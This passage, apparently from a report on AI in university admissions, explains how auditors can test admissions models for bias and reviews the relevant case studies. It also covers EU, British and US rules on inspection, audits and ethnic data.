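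The Zucker School of Medicine comes closer to letting AI decide. Its tool sorts about 5,000 applications a year into "yes", "no" and "further review", and the committee considers only the between 1,500 and 2,000 applications in the "yes" and "further review" groups. At least 3,000 applicants are therefore eliminated at a stage run by the tool. AAMC also reports that staff will review the tools' recommendations, but it doesn't say how closely they check the rejections.

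NYU Grossman trained its screener on more than 14,000 applications from 2013 to 2017 and the human decisions on them. Both schools adopted their tools after trials in which the AI's recommendations matched those of human reviewers. St George's relied on the same kind of evidence in 1979.

Tools that evaluate applicants still seem uncommon. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 2,800 institutions in July 2025 and received 345 responses. Fewer than 5% of respondents used AI to review written application materials, though 16% were considering automatic scoring. The low response rate makes these figures uncertain, and the survey covered the admissions round before Virginia Tech introduced its tool. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported that by January 2026, admissions departments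 across the country were turning to AI for help with essays and transcripts.

Prakash and Seyam cite a much higher figure. In a 2023 survey by the magazine Intelligent, half of 400 institutions said they used AI in admissions. That survey counted uses such as communicating decisions to applicants, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the later one. In Bloem and colleagues' survey, a third of colleges used AI chatbots.

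Gooch and Haviland surveyed American graduate admissions staff in February 2025 for *The Algorithm at the Gate* (2026). Of the 125 who answered the questions on bias, 90% had at least some idea of what bias in AI meant, but only 23% felt confident enough to act on what they knew. Most also disagreed that AI would make admissions fairer in the next two to four years.

### Changing the name

Collier needed only one applicant to expose bias in the St George's program, because it had entries for sex and ethnic origin and gave the same application the same score every time. A language model that reads essays may not have these entries. The auditor then has to signal sex or ethnic origin in another way, usually through the applicant's name, and compare matched applications in a paired test.

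The first difficulty is randomness. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it may score the same essay 9 on one run and 8 on the next. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the auditor runs each version of the application n times, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of

σ × √(2/n)

If a model's scores for the same version of an application have a standard deviation of one point, running each of two versions once gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference between their scores, so a two-point difference could easily be chance. Running each version 50 times and comparing the averages reduces the standard error to 0.2 points.

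Some tools vary much less. Graham Keir, who advises the Zucker school on AI, told AAMC that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. This is plausible for Zucker's tool, which uses structured facts such as academic credentials. Language models can also be consistent. *AI与人* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that a team led by the University of Cambridge had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 undergraduate essays, and that repeated marks for the same essay barely changed. These essays came from university assignments and exams, so results might differ for application essays.

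An auditor should first measure how much the model's decisions vary by submitting some applications twice, unchanged. If 3% of them get a different decision the second time, a 3% rate of differences after a name change is very weak evidence that the name mattered. Consistent scores make bias easier to detect, but a consistent tool may apply the same bias to every application.

Names are also an imperfect signal, as they were in Collier and Burke's study. A name can suggest age, religion or social class as well as ethnic origin, so an auditor who uses one pair of names can't tell which of these affected the model's output. Using many names for each group reduces this problem, but a name test can't detect bias in a tool that never receives the name. The version that Keir tested for Zucker left out name, birthplace and photograph, so a name test would find no difference, whatever else the tool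 had learned.

Essays contain other clues that remain when an auditor changes the name. Prakash and Seyam cite earlier research in which AI could infer an applicant's gender and household income from personal essays, and Isley and colleagues' model recognised gender from applications. Suppose an essay describes captaining the hockey team at a girls' school. Changing the name from Emma to James leaves the girls' school in the text, so the model receives a contradictory application that no real applicant would send.

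The auditor can edit the essay too, replacing the girls' school with a boys' school. Each further edit makes the applicant's sex clearer but may change something that legitimately affects the score. To check for this, the auditor can edit a second set of essays in ways unrelated to sex, such as replacing one town with another, and see how much the scores change.

Writing style is harder to deal with. In the Cambridge-led study, all three models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. If an admissions model does the same, it could disadvantage applicants who write in a second language, even when their ideas are just as good. A name test would miss this effect, but the auditor could test for it by having writers express the same content in plainer and more elaborate English.

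Auditors can learn just as much by changing other material. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) describes a 2021 test of Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants from videos. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting found that the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. A bookshelf has no obvious connection with sex or ethnic origin, but rewarding one may favour applicants who have a study at home.

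### How many pairs an audit needs

If changing the name alters the decision in 3 of every 100 pairs, an auditor who tests 200 pairs can expect about six differences. The result of Esmail and Everington's hospital experiment also depended on six differences. With so few, all six must favour the same group for the p-value to be as low as 0.03. If five favour one group and one favours the other, the p-value rises to 0.22, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

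Even if the model always penalises the same group, an audit of 200 pairs will miss the bias about 44% of the time. In those cases, chance produces five or fewer differences, and even five in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The table shows how larger audits can still detect bias when some differences go in the other direction.

| Pairs tested | Expected differences | Least lopsided split with p below 0.05 |
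|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 6 to 0 |
| 500 | 15 | 12 to 3 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 21 to 9 |

A 3% effect is worth finding because it would change about 600 decisions at a university with 20,000 applicants from the penalised group.

Comparing scores is much more efficient than comparing decisions, because a penalty changes the decision only for applicants near the cut-off but may change the score for everyone. Suppose a model takes 0.2 points off for a foreign name, and the difference between paired scores has a standard deviation of one point. With 200 pairs, the average difference has a standard error of

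1 / √200 ≈ 0.07

An audit of this size would detect the penalty about four times in five. Applicants and outside researchers rarely see the scores, though, so they may have to work with decisions alone.

Virginia Tech could run a far larger test. Gecker reports that the university's tool can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, which is more than it received from its record 57,622 applicants, who each submitted four. Staff could rescore every essay with altered names in about the same time. Preparing the altered essays and checking that they still made sense would take longer, but a sample of a few thousand would be enough for most purposes.

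### What outcome data can show

Outcome data describe real applicants, so they include the effects of essays, schools and other proxies that a name test leaves alone. The simplest measure is the ratio of selection rates:

ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of another

A common guideline, the 80% rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. Prakash (2025), in *Identifying, Measuring, and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in AI Admission Systems*, applied it to the same 9,315 computer science applications from 2014 to 2024 that she studied with Seyam. She then trained a neural network on the decisions up to 2022, checked its progress on applications from 2023 and tested it on those from 2024. Its predictions matched the university's decisions in 74% of the test cases.

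| Comparison | Ratio in past decisions | Ratio in the model's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Women and gender-neutral applicants to men | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Hispanic applicants to others | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Non-citizens to US citizens | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The model widened the gap in admission rates between citizens and non-citizens. We can calculate from the ratios and rate differences Prakash reports that the university admitted about 73% of citizens and 25% of non-citizens, while the model would have admitted about 93% and 23%. The ratio of the non-citizen rate to the citizen rate fell mostly because the model would have admitted more citizens, which the ratio alone doesn't show.

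For sex, the thesis describes the model as strongly favouring men and reports a 551% increase in bias. But a ratio of 1.29 means that the model selected women at a higher rate than men. The percentage is large because the original ratio was very close to 1, so even a moderate departure from equality was several times the original gap.

None of these ratios takes qualifications into account. Suppose a tool accepts half of all applicants with high grades and a tenth of those with low grades, regardless of group. If half of one group has high grades but only a quarter of another does, their selection rates will be 30% and 20%. The ratio is 0.67, a clear warning under the 80% rule, even though the tool treats applicants with the same grades identically. Comparing equally qualified applicants, as McManus's studies did, avoids this error.

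The auditor still has to decide which qualifications to hold equal. An AI essay score is a poor choice when the audit is testing the essay scorer, because adjusting for the score would hide the bias the auditor is looking for. At Virginia Tech, an auditor could instead compare the AI scores of men and women whose essays received the same human score. As at St George's, this comparison could reveal only bias that the model had added.

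Equal results can also mislead. In an older study, language models that searched application essays for personal qualities, such as a willingness to help others, seemed to credit all demographic groups evenly, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. This is reassuring if the groups' essays were equally good, but if one group's essays were better, the models undervalued them.

The ratio of two groups' selection rates is uncertain when either group is small. Suppose a tool selects 8 of 40 minority applicants and 300 of 1,000 others. The ratio is 0.67, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 1.25, so the minority could be at a severe disadvantage or at an advantage. With ten times as many minority applicants and the same selection rate, the interval would narrow to between 0.54 and 0.83. Prakash counted only 883 applications from the United States in the whole period. About 6%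 of those applicants described themselves as Black, which is roughly 53 applications, or about five a year.

Applicants who decline to answer questions about race make the groups smaller still, and may not resemble those who answer. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against considering race in admissions. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of applicants in Prakash and Seyam's thesis data who did not report their race rose by 66%, while total applications rose from 735 to 1,486. If the 66% refers to the number of applicants, as they describe it, the share not answering fell by almost a fifth. That would not support their interpretation of the rise as a sign of growing reluctance to disclose race.

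When some applicants don't state their race, the ratio of Black to white admission rates that a university calculates can differ substantially from the true one. Suppose a university admits 30% of white applicants and 24 of the 100 applicants who say they are Black, a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 Black applicants leave the question blank. The university would calculate 0.8 however many of those 50 it admitted, but the true ratio would be 0.64 if it admitted five of them and 0.98 if it admitted 20.

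Prakash and Seyam filled the blanks with placeholder values such as "unknown". They had to leave military service and whether applicants were the first in their family to attend university out of part of the analysis, because too few people had answered those questions. They suspected that their model had used the placeholder for those two items to predict the decision. If so, applicants could gain or lose by not answering an optional question.

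### A model that used sex when the rule did not

Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, compared a model's mistakes across groups. They had records of about 19,500 people who applied to a large urban university between 2017 and 2023, and trained models to predict which of them the School of Science had admitted directly. They counted a prediction as a mistake if it differed from the school's decision. The table gives averages over 500 random divisions of the data for the roughly 11,600 applicants who had to submit test scores.

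| Group | School admitted, model rejected | School did not admit, model admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| White | 7.9% | 19.7% |
| First in family to attend university | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| Others | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| Women | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| Men | 8.8% | 18.4% |

The model's mistakes therefore tended to help white applicants and those whose parents had attended university. The differences barely changed as the researchers increased the number of divisions from ten to 500, so an unlucky choice of test cases is unlikely to explain them. The gaps between men and women stayed below five percentage points, the threshold Van Busum and Fang chose for bias.

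An audit that checked only overall accuracy would have missed most of this. In one split of the same data, the model was right about 87.3% of non-white applicants and 88.4% of white ones, because the two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out. When the researchers removed test scores for all applicants, accuracy fell to 77.5% for non-white applicants and 82.6% for white ones, which widened the gap. The paper's text reports no significant differences in accuracy, but one of its tables marks that wider gap as exceeding the threshold.

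Part of the pattern may come from differences in how often the school admitted each group. When the data on an applicant are inconclusive, a model tends to predict the more common outcome. If the school admitted a smaller share of non-white applicants, the model would wrongly reject a larger share of those the school admitted, even if its predictions were equally well founded for both groups. Van Busum and Fang note that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once unless the groups have equal admission rates or the predictions are perfect.

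When the university required test scores, the school based its decisions on those scores and high-school grades, and applicants needed a grade average of at least 3.0 and a test score of at least 1080. More surprisingly, shuffling the variable that marked applicants as female reduced the model's accuracy almost as much as shuffling their grades.

The researchers don't explain this, but the type of model may be responsible. The model added the items into a single weighted score with one cut-off, whereas the school had two separate minimums. An applicant with excellent test scores but a grade average of 2.9 fails the school's rule but could easily pass the model's. Sex and family background were linked to the pattern of grades and scores, so they may have helped the model correct some of these errors. If so, the model learned to use sex even though the decisions it was trained on did not depend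 on it. The evidence from St George's could not establish whether copying past decisions had added this kind of bias.

A flip test would have exposed the model's use of sex directly, since the model had entries for sex. It would not have shown whether the school's grade and test minimums were fair. Van Busum and Fang state that they tested the model, not the policy.

### What inside access adds

An outside auditor who can submit applications and see the results could run most of the tests described so far, provided the results come from the system in use. Goyal and colleagues' simulation showed the importance of this condition. The university would have to let the auditor confirm that the tested version is the one scoring real applicants, and repeat the test after each update.

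Casper and colleagues object that query tests depend on which cases the auditor thinks of trying, and this objection applies strongly to essays. Few people would have guessed that a bookshelf could raise a score. With access to a model's weights, an auditor can calculate which words or images most affected the score, and then test those. The training data can also suggest what to test. If past readers gave low scores to essays that mentioned a particular country, the auditor knows to change that country in a paired test.

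But explanations drawn from inside a model can be wrong, as Prakash's attempt to correct her model shows. She retrained it, giving some past applications more weight than others to try to reduce the gap between citizens and non-citizens. She then used SHAP, which estimates how far each item pushed a prediction up or down. The estimates suggested that being a non-citizen now counted less against applicants, and she concluded that the correction had partly worked.

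The decisions showed the opposite. The ratio of the non-citizen selection rate to the citizen rate fell from 0.25 to 0.08, which implies that the corrected model would have admitted about 97% of citizens and 8% of non-citizens. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. An auditor who looked only at the explanation and the accuracy would have approved a model that rejected almost all non-citizens. Prakash had inside access, so she could retrain the model and examine its reasoning, but she still needed a simple count of who was admitted.

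Records of how staff use a tool may be more valuable than the model's weights. At Zucker, the greatest risk is to applicants whom the tool labels "no", because the committee doesn't normally read their files. The school could pick 300 of them at random and have reviewers read them without knowing the label. If the reviewers would have interviewed none of the 300, the true share is unlikely to exceed

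3 / 300 = 1%

Up to about 30 of the 3,000 rejected applicants could still have deserved an interview. To look for bias, the school would need to sample each group of applicants separately. An outsider couldn't do any of this without the rejected applications. Reviewers who shared the tool's prejudices would miss some of its mistakes, so the school should also compare the reviewers' decisions on equally qualified applicants from different groups.

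Each time Virginia Tech runs its tool, it already produces pairs of human and AI scores, along with the results of any second readings. Auditors could use these records to check whether the tool disagreed with people more often about some groups' essays, and whether second readers usually agreed with the human score or the AI score.

### Do a model's statistics matter to applicants?

Narayanan doubts that such tests reveal much about justice. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best vaguely connected to what happens to people, and that asking whether an algorithm is fair in isolation is a category error, because only the whole decision-making process can be fair or unfair.

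One of his reasons is that a tool can treat groups equally and still be useless. A program that scored applicants at random would pass most bias tests. Companies selling hiring software advertise their bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. Accuracy is also a concern with essay scorers. 张 reports that in the Cambridge-led study, the AI marks matched the degree class given by human examiners only about half the time. The models also pulled marks towards the middle, scoring excellent essays lower and weak ones higher. That alone would not change the order of applicants, but extra marks for length and vocabulary could.

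He also argues that the effect of a score depends on the people who use it. When Kentucky judges began receiving scores that estimated the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. The gap did not come from a racial difference in the scores, so a test of the scoring model alone would have missed it. An admissions model could have a similarly uneven effect if some departments follow its scores closely and others ignore them.

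His other objections concern matters that no statistical test can settle. A rejected applicant may need an explanation and a way to appeal, for instance because the tool misread a transcript. Narayanan observes that organisations resist these protections because they require staff time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. It is also a political question how much inequality a university should accept in its results when groups have had unequal opportunities.

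These arguments count more against treating a passed audit as proof that a system is just than against testing itself. Narayanan accepts that measures of fairness can work as diagnostics that alert people to a discriminatory process. He also notes that Amazon abandoned a CV-screening program after finding that it was biased by gender, and that a British police force changed a risk-assessment tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for such results, but critics need evidence to apply that pressure, and Collier's two scores provided it at St George's.

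His objection also applies more to some tests than to others. Van Busum and Fang studied models that, as far as their paper reports, nobody used to admit anyone, so the models' error rates show a risk of harm rather than harm to actual applicants. Comparing the offers that equally qualified applicants received measures the whole admissions process, including the decisions of the people who read the scores. The equivalent for the Kentucky courts is comparing who was free after a bail hearing, and that comparison revealed the difference between counties.

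A model's statistics also matter more when less human judgement follows them. At Virginia Tech, a person scores every essay and people make the final decisions, so even a clearly biased model might change few results. At Zucker, a rejection by the tool may end an application, in which case a difference in rejection rates between equally qualified men and women would be very close to a difference in who gets an interview.

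## Who may inspect admissions systems, and with what data

Most tests for bias require the model, its logs or the records of rejected applicants, which only the university has. As of December 2026, neither European Union law, British law nor American federal law gives applicants or independent researchers a general right to test an admissions model. Regulators can obtain much more, but the EU's main duties on admissions systems do not apply until December 2027, and the American government has largely given up enforcing its rules against unintended discrimination.

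### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to determine who gets into an educational institution. The Act puts duties on the provider, which develops the system, and on the deployer, which uses it. A university that builds a model for its own admissions has both sets of duties.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* requires a provider to examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. The provider must also consider where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The system must automatically record events as it runs. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to reject the system's output. A public university must also assess the risks to fundamental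 rights before first using the system.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for admissions. Bias went undiscovered for about four years at St George's and more than 12 at Tokyo Medical University, so a university that kept only six months of logs would have deleted most of the evidence.

Providers of admissions systems check their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the result. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and training data, and in some circumstances the source code. Equality bodies can also request the documentation, and can ask for a technical test if the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone has broken the law. Only officials have these powers, which amount to the inside access that Casper and colleagues wanted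 for auditors.

The Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes programs that just carry out rules written by people. Tokyo Medical's formula and a French admissions commission's spreadsheet of weights would therefore probably fall outside it. St George's program might too, depending on how Franglen set its weights. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply to all three.

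The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The delay covers the Act's duties on data, logs and oversight, according to *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *EU AI Act*, by the law firm Shumaker, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses including education. Systems already in use by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

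### What British regulators can demand

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits universities from discriminating when they choose students. It also requires public authorities, including universities, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never tried to establish, itself or through others, whether the facial recognition software it used was biased by race or sex.

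The software's maker had kept its training data confidential, and an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The court decided that neither fact removed the need to check the software. A British university would be in a similar position if it bought an admissions model on the seller's assurances and relied on its staff to catch mistakes.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) replaced the CRE in 2007. Like the CRE, it must suspect an unlawful act before it investigates a named university. But the Equality Act 2006 also lets it assess whether a public authority has met the equality duty without such a suspicion. In both cases it can demand information, documents and oral evidence, so it could ask a university, before anyone complained, how the university had tested its model.

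The EHRC can demand only information a university already has, so it may not be able to make the university run a new test. The Data Protection Act 2018 gives the data protection regulator the extra power to require an organisation to let it observe personal data being processed on the premises. Collier did much the same when he watched Evans enter an application.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions. It lets organisations make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided they tell the person, listen to objections and offer a human review. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Notice and human review help an applicant whose transcript the program misread, but they do little to reveal bias because each applicant learns only about their own case.

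Outsiders can get some outcome data. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 provides for English universities to publish the numbers of applications, offers and acceptances by sex, ethnicity and social background. Researchers can request more under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, though universities can refuse if answering would identify people or cost too much. The published totals include the applicant numbers that Collier and Burke lacked, but they do not compare applicants with the same grades, so they cannot show disadvantage in McManus's sense.

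### The American retreat from disparate impact

American lawyers use the term *disparate impact* for roughly what British law calls indirect discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits race discrimination by universities that receive federal money, but the statute itself covers only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies issued regulations that also banned unjustified disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations, so a rejected applicant depends on the government to enforce them.

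In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. According to Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, a department memo of 9 June 2026 signalled that the administration would no longer pursue such claims, though a later administration could reverse this.

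A program like the one at St George's could still be challenged because it explicitly penalized applicants for their race. A model like GRADE, which might have disadvantaged people through their colleges or recommendation letters, would be much harder to challenge. Title IX, which prohibits sex discrimination in education, leaves a different gap because it does not cover admissions to private undergraduate colleges.

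Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law suits algorithmic decisions better than human ones. A claimant usually has to identify the practice that caused the disparity. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide class action because thousands of managers had each made decisions in their own way. By contrast, in a case about the hiring software company Workday, a federal court described an AI screening system as a "unified policy" that affected all the claimants.

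An investigator can also rerun a program with different inputs, which is impossible with a manager. If the defendant claims that the program's criteria are necessary, the investigator can remove one and measure what changes. Nobody has to understand how the model works internally, because the legal test is based on results.

Kim and Eisler's argument fits St George's, where two entries were enough to reveal a penalty. It is weaker when people read the files after seeing a model's score, because the practice being challenged then includes their judgement. It also transfers poorly to admissions because it draws mainly on employment, housing and lending, where people can bring disparate impact claims themselves.

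Kim and Eisler accept that few successful cases have followed, and blame a lack of information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler want regulators to have a right to see aggregate results, companies to report outcomes by protected group, and testers who use invented profiles to be able to sue.

American testers already have more legal protection than Esmail and Everington had when police arrested them. In 2020, a federal court found that using fictitious profiles to audit websites did not break the main computer crime law. But an invented college application may need a transcript and a teacher's reference, and forging those could be a different offence.

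### Washington's demand for admissions records

The federal government has demanded more data on race than ever, even while retreating from disparate impact. The Education Department opened its Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS) on 18 December 2025. The survey collects colleges' data on admissions, financial aid and student outcomes, broken down by race, sex, test scores, grades and income, for the current year and the six before it, according to the National Law Review.

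Seventeen states sued over the survey in March 2026. On 3 April a federal judge, Dennis Saylor, blocked its enforcement against their public institutions. He held that the survey was probably unlawful because the department had imposed a 120-day timetable without explaining it or properly considering objections and alternatives, as *States Get Injunction Against Department Of Education Data Reporting Rule* (Mealey's, 2026) reports. Three weeks later he extended the order to 178 more colleges, according to *More Colleges Excused From Federal Admissions Diversity Survey* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that the April ruling left the survey in force for more than 2,000 four-year institutions outside the case.

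The judge objected to how the department had introduced the survey, and the colleges' experience supports his objection. *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting* (Keller, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 600 college data staff. Only 17% of institutions had all seven years of undergraduate data, and 87% said unclear definitions had made the work harder (Alonso, 2026, *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome*). Some colleges had not kept records of applicants who never enrolled, so they could not reconstruct their applicant pools. The same gap undermined Collier and Burke's study.

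The Justice Department sued Harvard in February 2026 for admissions records, to check that the university had stopped favouring applicants by race. A judge dismissed the case on 2 November because the department had skipped steps the law requires before a lawsuit (Rahman, 2026, *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*). The department can sue again, and the judge expressly left open whether the government may demand data on individual applicants.

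Those records would be far more useful to an auditor than the survey's totals. The totals group applicants by grade band, and applicants in the same band may still have quite different grades, a problem that weakened Esmail's study of medical schools. An auditor also cannot tell from totals whether a program or a person rejected someone. Both kinds of data could reveal a disadvantage for any racial group, but the government's stated concern at Harvard was preference for minorities, so it may not look for bias against them.

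### What happened when New York required audits

New York City requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The requirement, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 and does not cover university admissions.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the summary must give each sex and racial group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool produces scores, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish very low impact ratios and keep using the tool.

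About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check what 391 employers had published. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions.

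If a similar definition applied to universities, it would probably cover Zucker's screener, because the committee does not normally consider applicants the screener labels "no". Virginia Tech could argue that its essay model was exempt, because a human reader also scores each essay. The same model could therefore need an audit at one university but not at another.

The published audits are also weak evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 by November 2024. An employer could rely on data pooled from other companies, even if little or none came from its own hiring. Some auditors used invented test data, and at least one generated the applicants' scores at random. With random scores, about half of every group scores above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 whatever the real tool does.

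In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, so the true ratios may differ from the published ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios for which they had the necessary figures could have been below 0.8, the usual warning level, if in the worst case all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. Under a more realistic assumption, the figure fell to 28%.

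New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with its AI hiring law. New York's State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to identify offenders, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible.

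An admissions law modelled on New York's would probably produce equally patchy evidence. Regulators could avoid some of the problems by deciding which tools count, requiring each university's audit to use data from its own applicants, and keeping every audit in one public archive. In one promising change, the city has agreed to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. An inspector at a demonstration could ask for a flip test.

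### Staff who report a biased system

St George's might have stopped using its program two years earlier if Evans's manager had acted on his warning. Modern laws protect employees who give such warnings from retaliation, but they are less reliable at getting employers to consider the warnings.

In Britain, the Equality Act prohibits employers from punishing someone for alleging discrimination. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 separately protects workers who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking a legal obligation and that reporting it is in the public interest. They can report it to the employer or, under somewhat stricter conditions, to an appropriate regulator. Since 2013 the law has also covered mistreatment by colleagues. Such protection might have helped Collier when his colleagues ostracised him, though he would still have had to prove that they had harmed him because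 of his report.

Neither British law generally obliges an employer to investigate a warning. The EU's *Whistleblower Directive* (2019) requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally explain within three months what they have done about it. It also lets staff go directly to an outside authority. Evans had no deadline to point to and no channel that bypassed his manager.

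But the directive covers only some areas of EU law, including data protection but not discrimination. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, although the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027. Until then, someone who discovers that an admissions model marks down women may have to report the problem as a data protection breach or rely on national law.

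American law most strongly protects staff who report intentional discrimination. In *Jackson v. Birmingham Board of Education* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed a coach to sue for retaliation after he complained that his school treated its girls' team unfairly. Staff who report that a model has unequal effects, without any sign of intent, may have less protection, particularly now that the government no longer treats such effects as a priority.

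### The dispute over ethnic data

A university cannot compare how its model treats ethnic groups without knowing applicants' ethnicity. European law treats ethnic origin as sensitive and generally prohibits organisations from using it without a specific legal ground. Guessing it from surnames does not avoid this restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data indirectly revealing a sensitive characteristic receive the same protection. The law does not list sex as sensitive data, so universities can test for bias against women more easily.

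Article 4a of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It already applies, before the duties for high-risk systems take effect. The user must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. A university that buys a model may use this permission, but the article does not require it to test the model.

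Privacy advocates have good reasons to want such limits. Applicants cannot take back an answer once it has leaked or the rules on its use have changed. American applicants who stated their race in 2019 could not have known that the federal government would request figures based on their answers for possible enforcement six years later. Garcia (2026) argues in *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges* that it matters a great deal how such numbers are interpreted, "and by whom, and for what end".

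Removing names offers limited protection. Suppose a college divides its applicants into seven racial groups, two sexes and five bands each for grades, test scores and income. That makes

7 × 2 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,750 categories

A college with 1,000 applicants would have fewer than one applicant per category on average, and anyone who knew a few facts about an applicant might be able to find the other facts in that person's record.

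Some people object in principle to the state sorting its citizens by race. France's Conseil constitutionnel ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. This helps explain why there is so little evidence on ethnic origin in French admissions.

The case for collecting data on race is that schools can discriminate without it. UCCA's form had no question about race, so St George's used surnames and birthplaces instead. The lack of data kept outsiders from measuring the harm. Once researchers had applicants' own descriptions of their ethnic origin, they found that ethnic minority applicants were at a disadvantage at medical schools across Britain. The European Union accepts in the preamble to its 2026 regulation that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest.

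Some tests, such as paired tests with invented applicants, avoid the conflict because they require nobody's personal data, and the EU rule sensibly makes auditors consider such methods first. But auditors still need outcome data that includes ethnic origin to see how a model affects real applicants. The case for collecting this data is stronger than the case against, provided applicants can decline to answer and selectors never see their answers.

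In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted bias testing in principle but recommended that sensitive data be used only when strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Two of the safeguards in Article 4a could make an independent audit difficult. No other party may receive or access the sensitive data, which seems to rule out giving applicants' records to a researcher like McManus. The university must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

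British law is more flexible. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use ethnic data to monitor whether they treat ethnic groups equally, as long as they do not use it to make decisions about particular people and the processing is unlikely to cause substantial damage or distress. People can tell an organisation to stop using their data for this purpose.

Early deletion makes bias against small groups especially hard to detect, because an auditor may need several years of applicants to distinguish a disadvantage from chance. A university could delete individual answers but keep yearly counts of applicants and offers for each group and grade band, merging any categories small enough to identify someone. An auditor could then combine the counts from several years. They would not help, however, if the bias depended on something the university had not counted, such as the applicant's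 school.
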